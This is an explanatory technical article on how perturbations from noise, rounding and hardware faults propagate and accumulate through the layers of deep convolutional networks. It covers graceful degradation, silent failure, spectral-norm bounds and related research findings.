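# Error accumulation in deep convolutional networks under stress: graceful degradation and silent failure

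## Background: convolutional networks, stress and two ways of failing

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a prediction, such as the name of an object, by passing it through a series of numerical steps called layers. Each layer works on the previous layer's output, so when something such as sensor noise, a rounding error or a defective chip disturbs the numbers, every later layer computes with disturbed values. The difference from the clean computation is called a perturbation. It may die out in later layers, stay roughly the same size, or grow until the prediction changes. The prediction often stays right even when the numbers inside the network are far from their usual values, so it is hard to judge a network under stress from its predictions alone.

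### What the layers compute

An image enters the network as a grid of brightness values, or as three grids if it is in colour. The basic operation on it is convolution, which *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains step by step. A small grid of weights set by training, called the kernel, slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath it and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called the feature map.

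A 2 × 2 kernel whose rows are both 1, −1 detects vertical edges. For example, a 3 × 3 image whose rows are all 9, 9, 0 is bright on the left and dark on the right. The kernel fits in four places on this image. In the two left-hand places the products sum to 0, and in the two right-hand places they sum to 18, so both rows of the feature map are 0, 18.

Each output of a convolutional layer depends on a small patch of the input, and the layer applies the same weights at every position. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) calls these properties local connectivity and weight sharing. A disturbed pixel therefore affects only the few outputs whose patches contain it, at least in the first layer, while a disturbed weight can affect a whole feature map.

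Real layers apply many kernels, each of which sums over all the incoming feature maps and produces one map of its own. The step by which a kernel moves, called the stride, can be more than one pixel, and designers often pad the border of the input with zeros. For an input $i$ pixels wide, a kernel of width $k$, a stride $s$ and $p$ zeros on each side, the output is $\lfloor (i+2p-k)/s \rfloor + 1$ pixels wide. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel on a 5 × 5 input with a stride of 2 and one ring of zeros gives a 3 × 3 map.

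Other operations sit between the convolutions. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Without a non-linear step, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. Pooling slides a window over a feature map and keeps only the maximum or average value in each window, which makes the map smaller and, as Dumoulin and Visin note, less sensitive to small shifts of the image. Normalisation subtracts a mean from the values in each feature map, divides them by a standard deviation, and then rescales them with constants learned in training. In batch normalisation, the most common form, the mean and standard deviation stay fixed after training, so the layer does not adapt when stress changes the values that reach it.

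Many deep networks also have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The block then only has to compute a correction to its input, and a perturbation in that input also passes through the shortcut. Researchers introduced these connections to address the "degradation problem", in which adding layers to a very deep network raises its training error. This problem differs from the loss of performance under stress.

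The network's last layer outputs one number per class, called a class score or logit, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. People usually read the largest of these as the network's confidence, here 84% for cat. But it is only a rescaling of the scores, so if a perturbation swapped the cat and dog scores, the network would predict dog with the same 84%.

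### Stress levels and relative layer error

To stress a network in a controlled way, an experimenter picks a kind of disturbance and raises its strength, called the stress level, in steps. The stress level can be the standard deviation for random noise, or the number of broken weights for hardware damage. For instance, in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) applied brightness changes, motion blur, elastic distortion and Gaussian noise to medical images at several intensities.

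The size of the disturbance at the input can be a poor guide to the damage, as Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They worked with adversarial images, which an attacker has altered very slightly so that a network misreads them, and trained two denoising networks to clean such images up before a classifier saw them. On the weaker of two attacks aimed at the classifier itself, one denoiser left a pixel error of 0.014 and the other 0.036. The classifier did far worse on the cleaner images: it got 20.0% of them right, against 51.4% for the others. To find out why, Liao and colleagues compared the clean and disturbed runs layer by layer, using the quantity

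$$E_l = \frac{\lVert f_l(x') - f_l(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ is the perturbed one, and $f_l$ is the list of numbers, or activations, that layer $l$ outputs. The relative layer error $E_l$ is the size of the change in these activations divided by the size of the clean activations. They traced the poor accuracy to small leftover noise that grew large in the top layers. The same formula works for a perturbation that arises inside the network if the activations of the stressed run replace $f_l(x')$.

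The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers. Liao and colleagues added up absolute values (the L1 norm). The other common choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. In the 3 × 3 example above, suppose noise raises the centre pixel from 9 to 10. The input changes by 1 out of a total of 54, a relative error of 1.9%. All four patches contain that pixel, so each row of the feature map changes from 0, 18 to −1, 19. The changes add up to 4 against a clean total of 36, so $E_l$ is 11.1%. ReLU then sets each −1 back to 0, which leaves a change of 2 in 36, or 5.6%. The convolution enlarged the relative error about sixfold and the ReLU halved it. With the Euclidean norm, the same three figures are 4.5%, 7.9% and 5.6%, a much smaller rise. Values of $E_l$ from studies that use different norms are therefore not directly comparable.

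A degradation curve plots accuracy, or $E_l$, against the stress level. Accuracy can stay flat while $E_l$ rises, as long as the leading class stays ahead of the runner-up.

### Gradual or sudden, visible or silent

Graceful degradation describes the shape of the performance curve. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) defines it as performance that "decreases gradually as the number of failures increases, without abrupt collapse". That work used a tiny network, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, on a regression task, but the definition also applies to image networks if "number of failures" is replaced with "stress level".

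Graceful degradation is a weaker property than it may sound. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, distinguish it from fault tolerance, which means working to specification despite broken parts, and from robustness, which concerns noisy inputs. They also warn that a system may hold up under a limited number of faults and then drop abruptly past some threshold, so steady accuracy under low stress is no evidence of a gradual decline later. The accuracy curve is also an average over many images. Each image's prediction is either right or wrong, so a smooth decline means that predictions for different images go from right to wrong at different stress levels.

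A failure is silent when neither the network's confidence nor any monitor flags the wrong output. Bungert and colleagues use the term for wrong predictions that come with a high confidence score. In one of their chest X-ray examples, whether the failure was silent depended on how confidence was scored. The softmax confidence was low, which would have exposed the error, but a second scoring method gave the same wrong prediction high confidence.

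Hardware engineers have a related term, silent data corruption. In *PHOENIX* (2026), a hardware fault becomes an error once it reaches the software, where it has no effect, silently corrupts the data, or crashes or hangs the program. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of language-model training, contrasts silent corruption with "fail-stop" errors that halt the run. Silent corruption rarely produces absurd numbers. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-centre graphics processor running small arithmetic programs. Only 1.01% of the corrupted values were infinities or "not a number" codes, which software can easily check for. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers.

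Silent data corruption and silent failure overlap, but either can occur without the other. Tung and colleagues counted any unflagged mismatch with the fault-free output as corruption, including a change in the last digit of one logit, which would almost always leave the predicted class the same. Silent failure can also occur on fault-free hardware, for example when the input is a blurred photograph.

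The table crosses the shape of the decline with its visibility, using invented cases.

| | Something flags the failure | Nothing flags the failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance falls gradually** | As images get noisier, accuracy slips, and confidence drops on the images the network gets wrong. A person can review those. | As images get noisier, accuracy slips from 95% to 90% to 80%, and the wrong answers come with high confidence. |
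| **Performance falls suddenly** | A hardware fault crashes the program. | A hardware fault sets part of a layer to zero. The program keeps running, and most of its answers are now wrong. |

The upper right-hand cell is easy to overlook because a gradual decline looks reassuring on a plot. Drawing that plot requires images with known labels, which nobody has in ordinary use, and users may be less likely to notice a slow loss of accuracy than a crash.

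### The belief that networks degrade gracefully

The idea that neural networks degrade gracefully became prominent in the 1980s among psychologists and computer scientists who built small networks as models of the mind. Studies of brain damage suggested that performance worsens gradually as neurons die and that no single neuron is essential, whereas a conventional program can fail outright when one instruction breaks. These researchers expected artificial networks to degrade as the brain does, and their small demonstrations supported this. A network that had stored pairs of patterns still produced a recognisable output after losing some connections, or when it received only part of a pattern.

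Engineers soon disagreed about how much component failure neural networks could tolerate, a dispute that Kulakov and colleagues review. Moore argued that computers with so many components would need especially good ones. But Mozer showed that units could be removed from a network without damaging its performance, and Tai found that a Hopfield network, a kind of associative memory, could tolerate losses of up to 40%. Belfore and Johnson concluded that the non-critical parts of a network need not be particularly reliable.

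Others objected that these were observations about particular networks. According to *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories*, the tolerance of Hopfield-type memories depends heavily on the physical faults assumed and on what the memory has stored. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning* reports, from work on character recognition, that tolerance is "not self-evident" and requires a suitable training scheme. In *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, Segee (1992) called the belief in inherent tolerance "simply not true". In his experiments, losing a single parameter could ruin what a standard multilayer network had learned. He also found that random, intermittent faults during training could make networks much more tolerant, which supports the view that tolerance depends on a network's design and training.

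Part of the disagreement comes from different standards. Segee tested function approximation, where the output has to be numerically close to a target, while a classifier only needs the right class to keep the highest score. Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, denied that networks are intrinsically fault tolerant, because single errors significantly affected the computation and retraining the damaged network did not hide them completely. A network could fail that test and still degrade gracefully. None of these older experiments used today's deep convolutional networks, so they are evidence against a general law but don't settle how such networks behave.

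*On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) makes a logical objection to the belief that neural networks are inherently fault tolerant. If a network gives the same result without certain neurons, its designer could have left them out, so a network with no neurons to spare should tolerate no failures. Networks do tolerate some failures because designers nearly always use more neurons than the task requires. Testing cannot guarantee this tolerance because there are too many combinations of failures to check. Even a chip with 150 neurons can lose 50 of them in about $2 \times 10^{40}$ ways. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* reports that people still commonly argue that networks are inherently fault tolerant because of their distributed structure and surplus capacity.

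Spare neurons help only if the network spreads its work over them. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a simple case. The output is the average of $n$ neurons that each output 1, and each neuron fails, outputting 0, with a small probability $p$. The network's output then falls by $p$ on average, with a variance of about $p/n$. If the network instead copies one neuron and ignores the rest, the average loss is still $p$, but the variance is about $p$ for any $n$. With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 100$, the first network nearly always loses at most a few hundredths of its output, while the second loses all of it one time in a thousand.

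El-Mhamdi and colleagues later derived a bound on the probability that random failures raise a network's loss by more than a chosen amount. The bound holds only if failures are rare, layers are wide, and neighbouring neurons compute similar things. The proof also approximates the network by a smooth function, and they point out that this approximation can fail for ReLU, the activation function that most convolutional networks use.

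## How one convolutional layer passes on a perturbation

A convolution only multiplies and adds, so the change it makes to a perturbation does not depend on the image. If $W$ stands for the convolution, $x$ for the clean input and $\delta$ for the perturbation, then $W(x+\delta) - Wx = W\delta$. The relative error does depend on the image, because its denominator is the size of the clean output. The layer's gain, the factor by which it multiplies the relative error it receives, is

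$$\text{gain} = \frac{\lVert W\delta\rVert \,/\, \lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert Wx\rVert \,/\, \lVert x\rVert}$$

The numerator is the factor by which the layer stretches the error, and the denominator is the factor by which it stretches the clean input. Relative error falls whenever the layer stretches the clean input more than it stretches the error. All norms in this section are Euclidean.

### The convolution as a matrix

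$W$ is a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. The edge-detecting kernel of the previous section has two rows, both (1, −1). When it is applied to a 3 × 3 image, $W$ has four rows and nine columns, and each row contains the kernel's four weights and five zeros.

The spectral norm $\lVert W\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ can stretch any input, which here is 3. A pattern of vertical stripes that makes the middle column darker and the outer columns brighter reaches this limit. Other perturbations grow less. A change to the centre pixel alone doubles in size because it enters all four outputs, while a change to a corner pixel keeps its size because it enters only one.

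The Frobenius norm $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here 4, and it determines how much the layer typically stretches random noise. If each of the $n$ inputs receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared size of the noise averages $n\sigma^2$ at the input and $\sigma^2\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ at the output. The typical stretch is therefore $\lVert W\rVert_F/\sqrt{n}$, or 4/3 in the example, well below the worst case of 3.

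*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) shows that, on a large image, a kernel multiplies the variance of random noise in each pixel by the sum of the kernel's squared weights. That sum is 4 for the edge kernel, so the standard deviation of the noise doubles. A 2 × 2 blurring kernel with four weights of 1/4 has a sum of 1/4, so it halves the standard deviation. The paper also proves that for kernels that pass smooth patterns and damp fine ones, which excludes edge detectors, the noise variance shrinks at least as fast as $1/k^2$ as the kernel width $k$ grows.

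The spectral norm is harder to compute, because $W$ is enormous for a layer with many channels and a large image. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, found an exact shortcut for convolutions that wrap around at the image border, which closely approximate ordinary ones. With one channel, the layer stretches each wave pattern in the image by a factor equal to the magnitude of the kernel's Fourier transform at that frequency. The largest of these factors is the spectral norm. For the edge kernel on a large image, it is 4, reached by one-pixel-wide vertical stripes. With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix that links input channels to output channels, and the layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices.

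Earlier work often rearranged the kernel's weights into a flat matrix and used that matrix's norm instead. For the edge kernel this gives 2, half the true value. The gap can be larger in real networks. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) computed exact norms for the convolutions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The norms ranged from 3.82 to 17.60. The first layer's norm was 15.92, while the paper's figures imply only about 4.1 for its flattened kernel.

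Each of these convolutions can therefore enlarge some perturbation by a factor of nearly four or more. A convolution can also enlarge many different patterns. In a larger trained ResNet, Sedghi and colleagues found that most layers had at least 10,000 independent directions with a stretch factor of 1 or more. But these figures describe absolute error, and a layer may enlarge the signal more than the error, which would reduce the relative error.

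### Why a strong response to the signal suppresses noise

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, compare the two effects in one quantity, the noise sensitivity. They add a random vector $\eta\lVert x\rVert$ to the input, where the components of $\eta$ are independent Gaussian values with variance 1, and take the average squared relative error at the output:

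$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert W(x+\eta\lVert x\rVert) - Wx\rVert^2}{\lVert Wx\rVert^2}\right]$$

By linearity the numerator is $\lVert x\rVert^2\lVert W\eta\rVert^2$. The average of $\lVert W\eta\rVert^2$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $W\,\mathbb{E}[\eta\eta^\top]\,W^\top$. Since the components of $\eta$ are independent with variance 1, $\mathbb{E}[\eta\eta^\top]$ is the identity matrix, and what remains is the trace of $WW^\top$, which equals $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$. Hence

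$$\psi = \frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2}{\lVert Wx\rVert^2}$$

The noise in this definition has an average squared size $n$ times that of the signal, so the layer typically multiplies relative error by $\sqrt{\psi/n}$. Relative error falls when $\psi$ is below $n$, even if $\psi$ is above 1.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how much depends on the signal. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

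which has $\lVert W\rVert_F^2 = 10$ and $\lVert W\rVert_2 = 3$, and add independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each input. For the signal (1, 1), the relative error at the input is 10%. The output signal is (3, 3), three times as large, while the noise grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{10/2}$, about 2.2. The relative error drops to 7.5%. The signal (1, −1) has the same size and receives the same noise, but $W$ leaves it unchanged, so the relative error rises to 22%. The noise sensitivities are 1.11 and 10.

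Random noise spreads over all directions, so it grows by an average of the layer's stretch factors. A signal along the direction with the largest factor grows more than the noise, provided the factors differ. The identity matrix gives no such advantage because its gain is 1 for every signal. Since $\lVert Wx\rVert$ is at most $\lVert W\rVert_2\lVert x\rVert$, noise sensitivity is at least $\lVert W\rVert_F^2/\lVert W\rVert_2^2$, a ratio known as the stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate. A large spectral norm can thus help against random noise if the signal lies along the dominant direction, although a perturbation along the same direction would grow just as much.

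The edge kernel shows the same dependence. On the 3 × 3 image with rows 9, 9, 0, its noise sensitivity is 12. With nine inputs, this means that random noise grows by about 15% relative to the signal. On an image made of the stripes that the kernel amplifies most, the noise would shrink to 0.44 times its original size relative to the signal.

Arora and colleagues also define a layer cushion $\mu$, the smallest value of $\lVert Wx\rVert/(\lVert W\rVert_F\lVert x\rVert)$ over the training images, where $x$ is the layer's input. The layer's largest noise sensitivity over those images is $1/\mu^2$. They measured the ratio in VGG-19, a 19-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. It was much higher in the trained network than in one with random weights, especially from the eighth layer up.

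Arora and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet, an older and shallower convolutional network, one on correct labels and one on randomly shuffled labels. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but the copy trained on correct labels had the larger cushion. Alignment between weights and signal thus seems to come from learning regularities in the images rather than from merely fitting the training data.

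*Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) proves, for a simplified setting, that the stable rank of a trained network's filters stays close to the rank of the clean data, even when noise in the training images sharply raises the stable rank of the data itself. If the clean data has low rank, the lower limit on noise sensitivity therefore stays low, but the sensitivity can still be higher for an image that lies far from the dominant directions.

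### ReLU, pooling and normalisation

ReLU never enlarges an absolute error. If a value is positive both with and without the perturbation, the error passes through unchanged. If it is negative in both cases, the error disappears. If the perturbation changes the value's sign, only part of the error remains. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly gives ReLU a worst-case stretch factor of 1.

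Relative error can still rise, because ReLU also removes signal. Suppose a layer outputs −10 and 1, and a perturbation raises the 1 to 2. The relative error is about 10% before ReLU and 100% after it. Arora and colleagues show that ReLU can raise the relative error by at most a factor of $c$, the activation contraction, which is the largest factor by which ReLU shrinks the clean activations of any training image. In their AlexNet comparison, the copy trained on correct labels had the smaller $c$.

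*Internal noise in deep neural networks* (Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova, 2026) found that in fully connected networks with a sigmoid activation, noise injected before the activation did less damage than noise injected after it. The sigmoid flattens out at both ends. The result does not carry over directly to ReLU, which has no upper plateau and passes on all the noise added to large positive values.

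Average pooling reduces errors most when they differ within its window. Averaging four values halves the standard deviation of independent noise but leaves an error that is equal on all four unchanged. Max pooling passes on the error of the value it selects. It also introduces a bias, as Kim and colleagues show, because the maximum of several noisy values tends to be too high. If four clean values are equal and each has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, their maximum is about $1.03\sigma$ too high on average. The typical (root-mean-square) error is about $1.25\sigma$, compared with $0.5\sigma$ for average pooling. The bias shrinks when one clean value is far above the others.

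Kim and colleagues tested whether this matters for accuracy by replacing the max pooling near the input of ResNet-50 with average pooling and comparing the two versions on images with Gaussian noise. Average pooling did better on all five datasets, but the gain varied widely. Test accuracy rose from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft models but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on bird species.

Zhang and colleagues give max pooling a worst-case factor of 1, which holds when the windows do not overlap. ResNet-50 uses 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, so a single value can be the maximum of four windows. An error in that value then appears four times in the output, which doubles the error's Euclidean norm.

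Batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a constant, the learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation. This scales the signal and the error equally, so it doesn't change their ratio within a channel. Subtracting the stored mean changes the ratio because it removes part of the signal and none of the error. For example, a channel with clean values of 10 and 12, a stored mean of 11, a stored standard deviation of 1 and no learned rescaling has normalised values of −1 and 1. An error of 0.1 on one value is 0.6% of the signal before normalisation and 7% after, measured by root mean square.

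A convolution's spectral norm is a poor guide to the size of the perturbation that leaves the block, because the normalisation that follows can shrink a large norm or enlarge a small one. The norms that Singla and Feizi report for ResNet-18 do not include this normalisation. Layer normalisation, which is less common in convolutional networks, computes its mean and standard deviation from the current input, so unlike batch normalisation with stored statistics, it can remove an error that shifts every value by the same amount.

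### How far a perturbed pixel reaches

In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, so one perturbed pixel changes the whole output. A 3 × 3 kernel with a stride of 1 passes it to at most nine positions in each feature map. Altinses and Schwung (2026), in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, calculate the expected size of the output error for random weights with mean zero:

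$$\text{fully connected: } M\sigma_W^2\sum_i \delta_i^2 \qquad\quad \text{convolutional: } \sigma_K^2\sum_i |S_i|\,\delta_i^2$$

Both expressions give the expected squared error. $M$ is the number of outputs of the fully connected layer, $\delta_i$ is the error on input $i$, and $|S_i|$ is the number of convolutional outputs that input $i$ reaches. $\sigma_W^2$ and $\sigma_K^2$ are the variances of the weights.

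A convolution passes on much less total error than a fully connected layer when their weights have equal variance, but in real layers they rarely do. A common rule for initial weights sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs that each output sums. Under this rule, with a 28 × 28 image and 676 outputs per layer, an error of 1 on a central pixel produces an expected total squared error of 1.7 after a fully connected layer and 2 after a convolution with one 3 × 3 kernel. The totals are similar, but the convolution concentrates its error in nine outputs, where the average squared error is about 87 times as large as in the fully connected layer's outputs.

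When several neighbouring pixels are wrong, their errors overlap in the same outputs. Altinses and Schwung point out that for trained weights, which are not independent, this overlap can raise or lower the total error. With the edge kernel, errors on two horizontal neighbours cancel if they have the same sign and add up if they have opposite signs, in the outputs whose patches contain both pixels.

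A perturbation to one pixel affects a region 3 pixels wide after one 3 × 3 convolution, 5 after two, and $2L+1$ after $L$, if the stride is always 1. Larger strides and pooling shrink the feature map, so the region's share of it grows faster. The error is usually uneven within the region. Through two 3 × 3 convolutions with one channel each, nine paths lead from the perturbed pixel to the centre of the region and only one to each corner.

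### Shared and independent errors

The formulas for random noise assume that the errors on different inputs are unrelated. Often they are not, for example when a camera makes the whole image too bright. For an output that sums $N$ inputs with weights $w_j$, an error of standard deviation $\sigma$ leads to an output variance of

$$\text{shared: } \sigma^2\Big(\sum_j w_j\Big)^2 \qquad\quad \text{independent: } \sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2$$

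In a plain average of 100 inputs, every weight is 1/100. Independent errors partly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of $\sigma/10$, while a shared error keeps its full size. But the edge kernel's weights sum to zero, so it removes a shared error and doubles the standard deviation of independent noise. In general, shared noise does more damage than independent noise when $N$ times the squared mean of the weights exceeds the mean of their squares (Semenova and Brunner, 2022, *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks*).

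Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks*, tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had one convolutional layer with five 3 × 3 kernels, whose 3,380 outputs fed a fully connected layer with one output per digit. They added noise after the convolution, either one random value shared by the whole layer or a separate value for each neuron. Two networks with almost the same test accuracy, 92.3% and 92.1%, passed on the shared noise very differently. The table gives the factor by which the output layer multiplied the noise variance for some of the digits.

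| Network and output | Shared noise | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1, digit 6 | 1,010,896 | 6,232 |
| Network 1, digit 3 | 8,309 | 5,137 |
| Network 2, digit 6 | 258,406 | 6,036 |
| Network 2, digit 1 | 791 | 6,283 |

Shared noise was worse than independent noise for all ten outputs of network 1, but for three outputs of network 2 the weights nearly cancelled, so independent noise was worse. Clean accuracy did not reflect this difference. The summing took place in a fully connected layer, but the same algebra applies to a convolution kernel.

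When Kolesnikov and Semenova added average pooling after the convolution, the variance from independent noise fell sharply. Pooling itself did not reduce shared noise, although networks trained with pooling passed on less additive shared noise because training had given them different output weights. Max pooling increased multiplicative noise, which grows with the signal, because it made the activations larger. The network with max pooling was still more accurate on clean images, at 96.7% against 92.7%.

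Convolutional networks also create shared errors through weight sharing. The compression analysis of Arora and colleagues treats the errors from simplified weights as roughly independent noise. Reusing one simplified kernel at every position breaks this assumption, so their method generates partly independent kernels for the different positions. Max pooling adds another shared error because it biases the output upward in every window.

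Noise that is independent across input pixels becomes correlated after one convolution, because neighbouring patches overlap. With the 2 × 2 blurring kernel, two horizontally adjacent outputs share two of their four input pixels, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the next layer averages these two outputs, the standard deviation of the noise falls by 13%, instead of the 29% it would fall if the errors were independent.

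## How errors add up from layer to layer

In a deep network, each layer multiplies the relative error it receives by its gain $a$ and may add a fresh relative error $b$, for example by rounding its results:

$$e_{l+1} = a\,e_l + b$$

If the input is clean, the error after $L$ layers is $b\,(1-a^L)/(1-a)$, or $Lb$ when $a = 1$. An error $e_0$ in the input adds another $a^L e_0$.

In a network of 50 layers that each add a 1% error, the total depends on the gain, the factor by which each layer multiplies the error it receives. With a gain of 0.9, earlier errors fade as layers add new ones, and the total levels off at about 10%. With a gain of 1, nothing fades, and the total is 50%. With a gain of 1.1, the total reaches about 1,160%, and the activations bear little relation to the clean ones. About half of that total comes from the first seven layers, whereas at a gain of 0.9 about half comes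 from the last seven.

These totals assume that every new error points in the same direction as the inherited one. Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add instead:

$$e_{l+1}^2 = a^2 e_l^2 + b^2$$

At a gain of 1, fifty independent errors of 1% give $\sqrt{50} \times 1\%$, or about 7%.

| Gain per layer | Errors in the same direction | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.3% |
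| 0.99 | 39% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 7.1% |
| 1.01 | 64% | 9.2% |
| 1.1 | 1,160% | 256% |

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, use the squared form to model networks with random bit flips in their stored weights. They distinguish the same three regimes: the error levels off if the gain is below 1, the squared error grows in proportion to depth if the gain is exactly 1, and the error grows exponentially if the gain is above 1.

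Errors that are not independent can also cancel. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (Guo, 2026) studies quantisation, which rounds a network's numbers to store them in fewer bits. Some quantisation methods adjust each layer to compensate for the error it inherits from earlier layers. In one of Guo's counterexamples, the inherited error contributes −ε to the output and the new rounding error contributes ε + ε². If ε is 1%, the two nearly cancel and leave an error of 0.01%. Removing the inherited error leaves 1.01%, about a hundred times as much. Guo proves that in linear networks compensation cannot raise the average squared error if the rounding errors are random, average zero whatever happened in earlier layers, and vary equally with and without compensation. This guarantee does not hold for networks with ReLU.

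Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, checked whether errors from different layers cancel in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. He rounded the networks' weights and activations to 6 bits and split the error at each layer into an inherited part and a new part. In the median network, the overlap between the two parts added only 5% of the new part's squared error to the total squared error. The errors therefore added up almost as if they were independent, reinforcing each other only slightly.

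The recurrence also assumes a constant gain, but the gain can fall as the error grows. *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (Semenova, Larger and Brunner, 2021) showed this in fully connected networks with an S-shaped activation function. In the simplest case, where all weights in a layer are equal, each layer multiplies the noise variance by roughly the square of the activation's slope. With a maximum slope of 1, the noise stayed near the level of a single neuron through 12 layers. With a maximum slope of 1.5, it grew quickly at first and then levelled off. Unlike with ReLU, the noise cannot grow without limit, because the outputs of these neurons lie between 0 and 1.

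### The worst-case bound

A layer's weights can stretch an error by at most their spectral norm, and ReLU never enlarges an absolute error. For a network that alternates the two, an error in the input can therefore grow by at most the product of the spectral norms:

$$\lVert\delta_{\text{out}}\rVert \le \lVert W_1\rVert_2\,\lVert W_2\rVert_2\cdots\lVert W_n\rVert_2\;\lVert\delta_{\text{in}}\rVert$$

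Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to rounding at every layer. If each layer receives an additional error of size at most $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes

$$\lVert\delta_{\text{out}}\rVert \le \varepsilon\sum_{k=1}^{n}\;\prod_{l=k}^{n}\lVert W_l\rVert_2$$

The bound is easy to compute and holds for every input, but it is usually far too pessimistic. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a CIFAR-10 example in which the product is 727, while the largest value measured on the data is 19.28. The gap widens with depth. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, report that the product for ResNet-50 was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest stretch of a small perturbation they found across 200,000 ImageNet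 photographs.

A measured maximum could miss a rare, much worse input. To look for one, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images to which a smaller network, ResNet-18, was most sensitive and blended them together. The distribution of stretch factors shifted upwards, but by less than a factor of two. The measured maximum is therefore a fair guide for images that resemble the training data, but worse inputs may exist elsewhere.

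One reason for the gap is that an error grows by the full product only if it leaves each layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, but together they leave every error unchanged. Fifty layers alternating this way have a bound of $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$, but a true stretch factor of 1.

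The activation function is another reason the product of the layers' norms can overestimate how much an error grows, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The product is a valid bound for any activation whose slope lies between −1 and 1, but the slope of ReLU is never negative. Suppose one layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x, -x)$, an activation function is applied to each number, and a second layer adds the results. Each layer has a norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is 2. If the activation takes absolute values, the output is $2|x|$, which reaches the bound. With ReLU, one of the two numbers is always zero and the output is $|x|$, so an error never grows.

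The product also concerns absolute error and ignores how much the network enlarges the clean signal. Maheshwari and colleagues measured how much error grew relative to the signal, from the input to the class scores, on 16,500 ImageNet images. For adversarial perturbations, this relative amplification averaged 102 in AlexNet and 117 in VGG-19. For random perturbations of the same size, it averaged less than 2 in AlexNet and about 3 in VGG-19. Spread evenly over the 19 layers of VGG-19, its figures correspond to gains per layer of about 1.28 for adversarial perturbations and 1.06 for random ones.

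### Order and chaos in random networks

Theorists have studied typical rather than worst-case growth in networks with random weights. When the layers are very wide, the inputs to the neurons follow a Gaussian distribution, and a few averages describe the whole layer. If the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs that each neuron sums, a layer multiplies the squared size of a small perturbation on average by

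$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(h)^2\big]$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function and $h$ is the Gaussian input to a neuron. The absolute error thus grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\chi}$ per layer. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) describes two regimes. In the ordered phase, $\chi$ is below 1 and the network maps nearby inputs ever closer together. In the chaotic phase, $\chi$ is above 1 and it drives them apart. Very deep networks are trainable only near the boundary between the phases, the "edge of chaos".

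Some authors express the same growth as a Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, defined so that a small perturbation grows like $e^{\lambda L}$ over $L$ layers. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) gives $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\chi$. A perturbation that grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer has an exponent of about 0.095.

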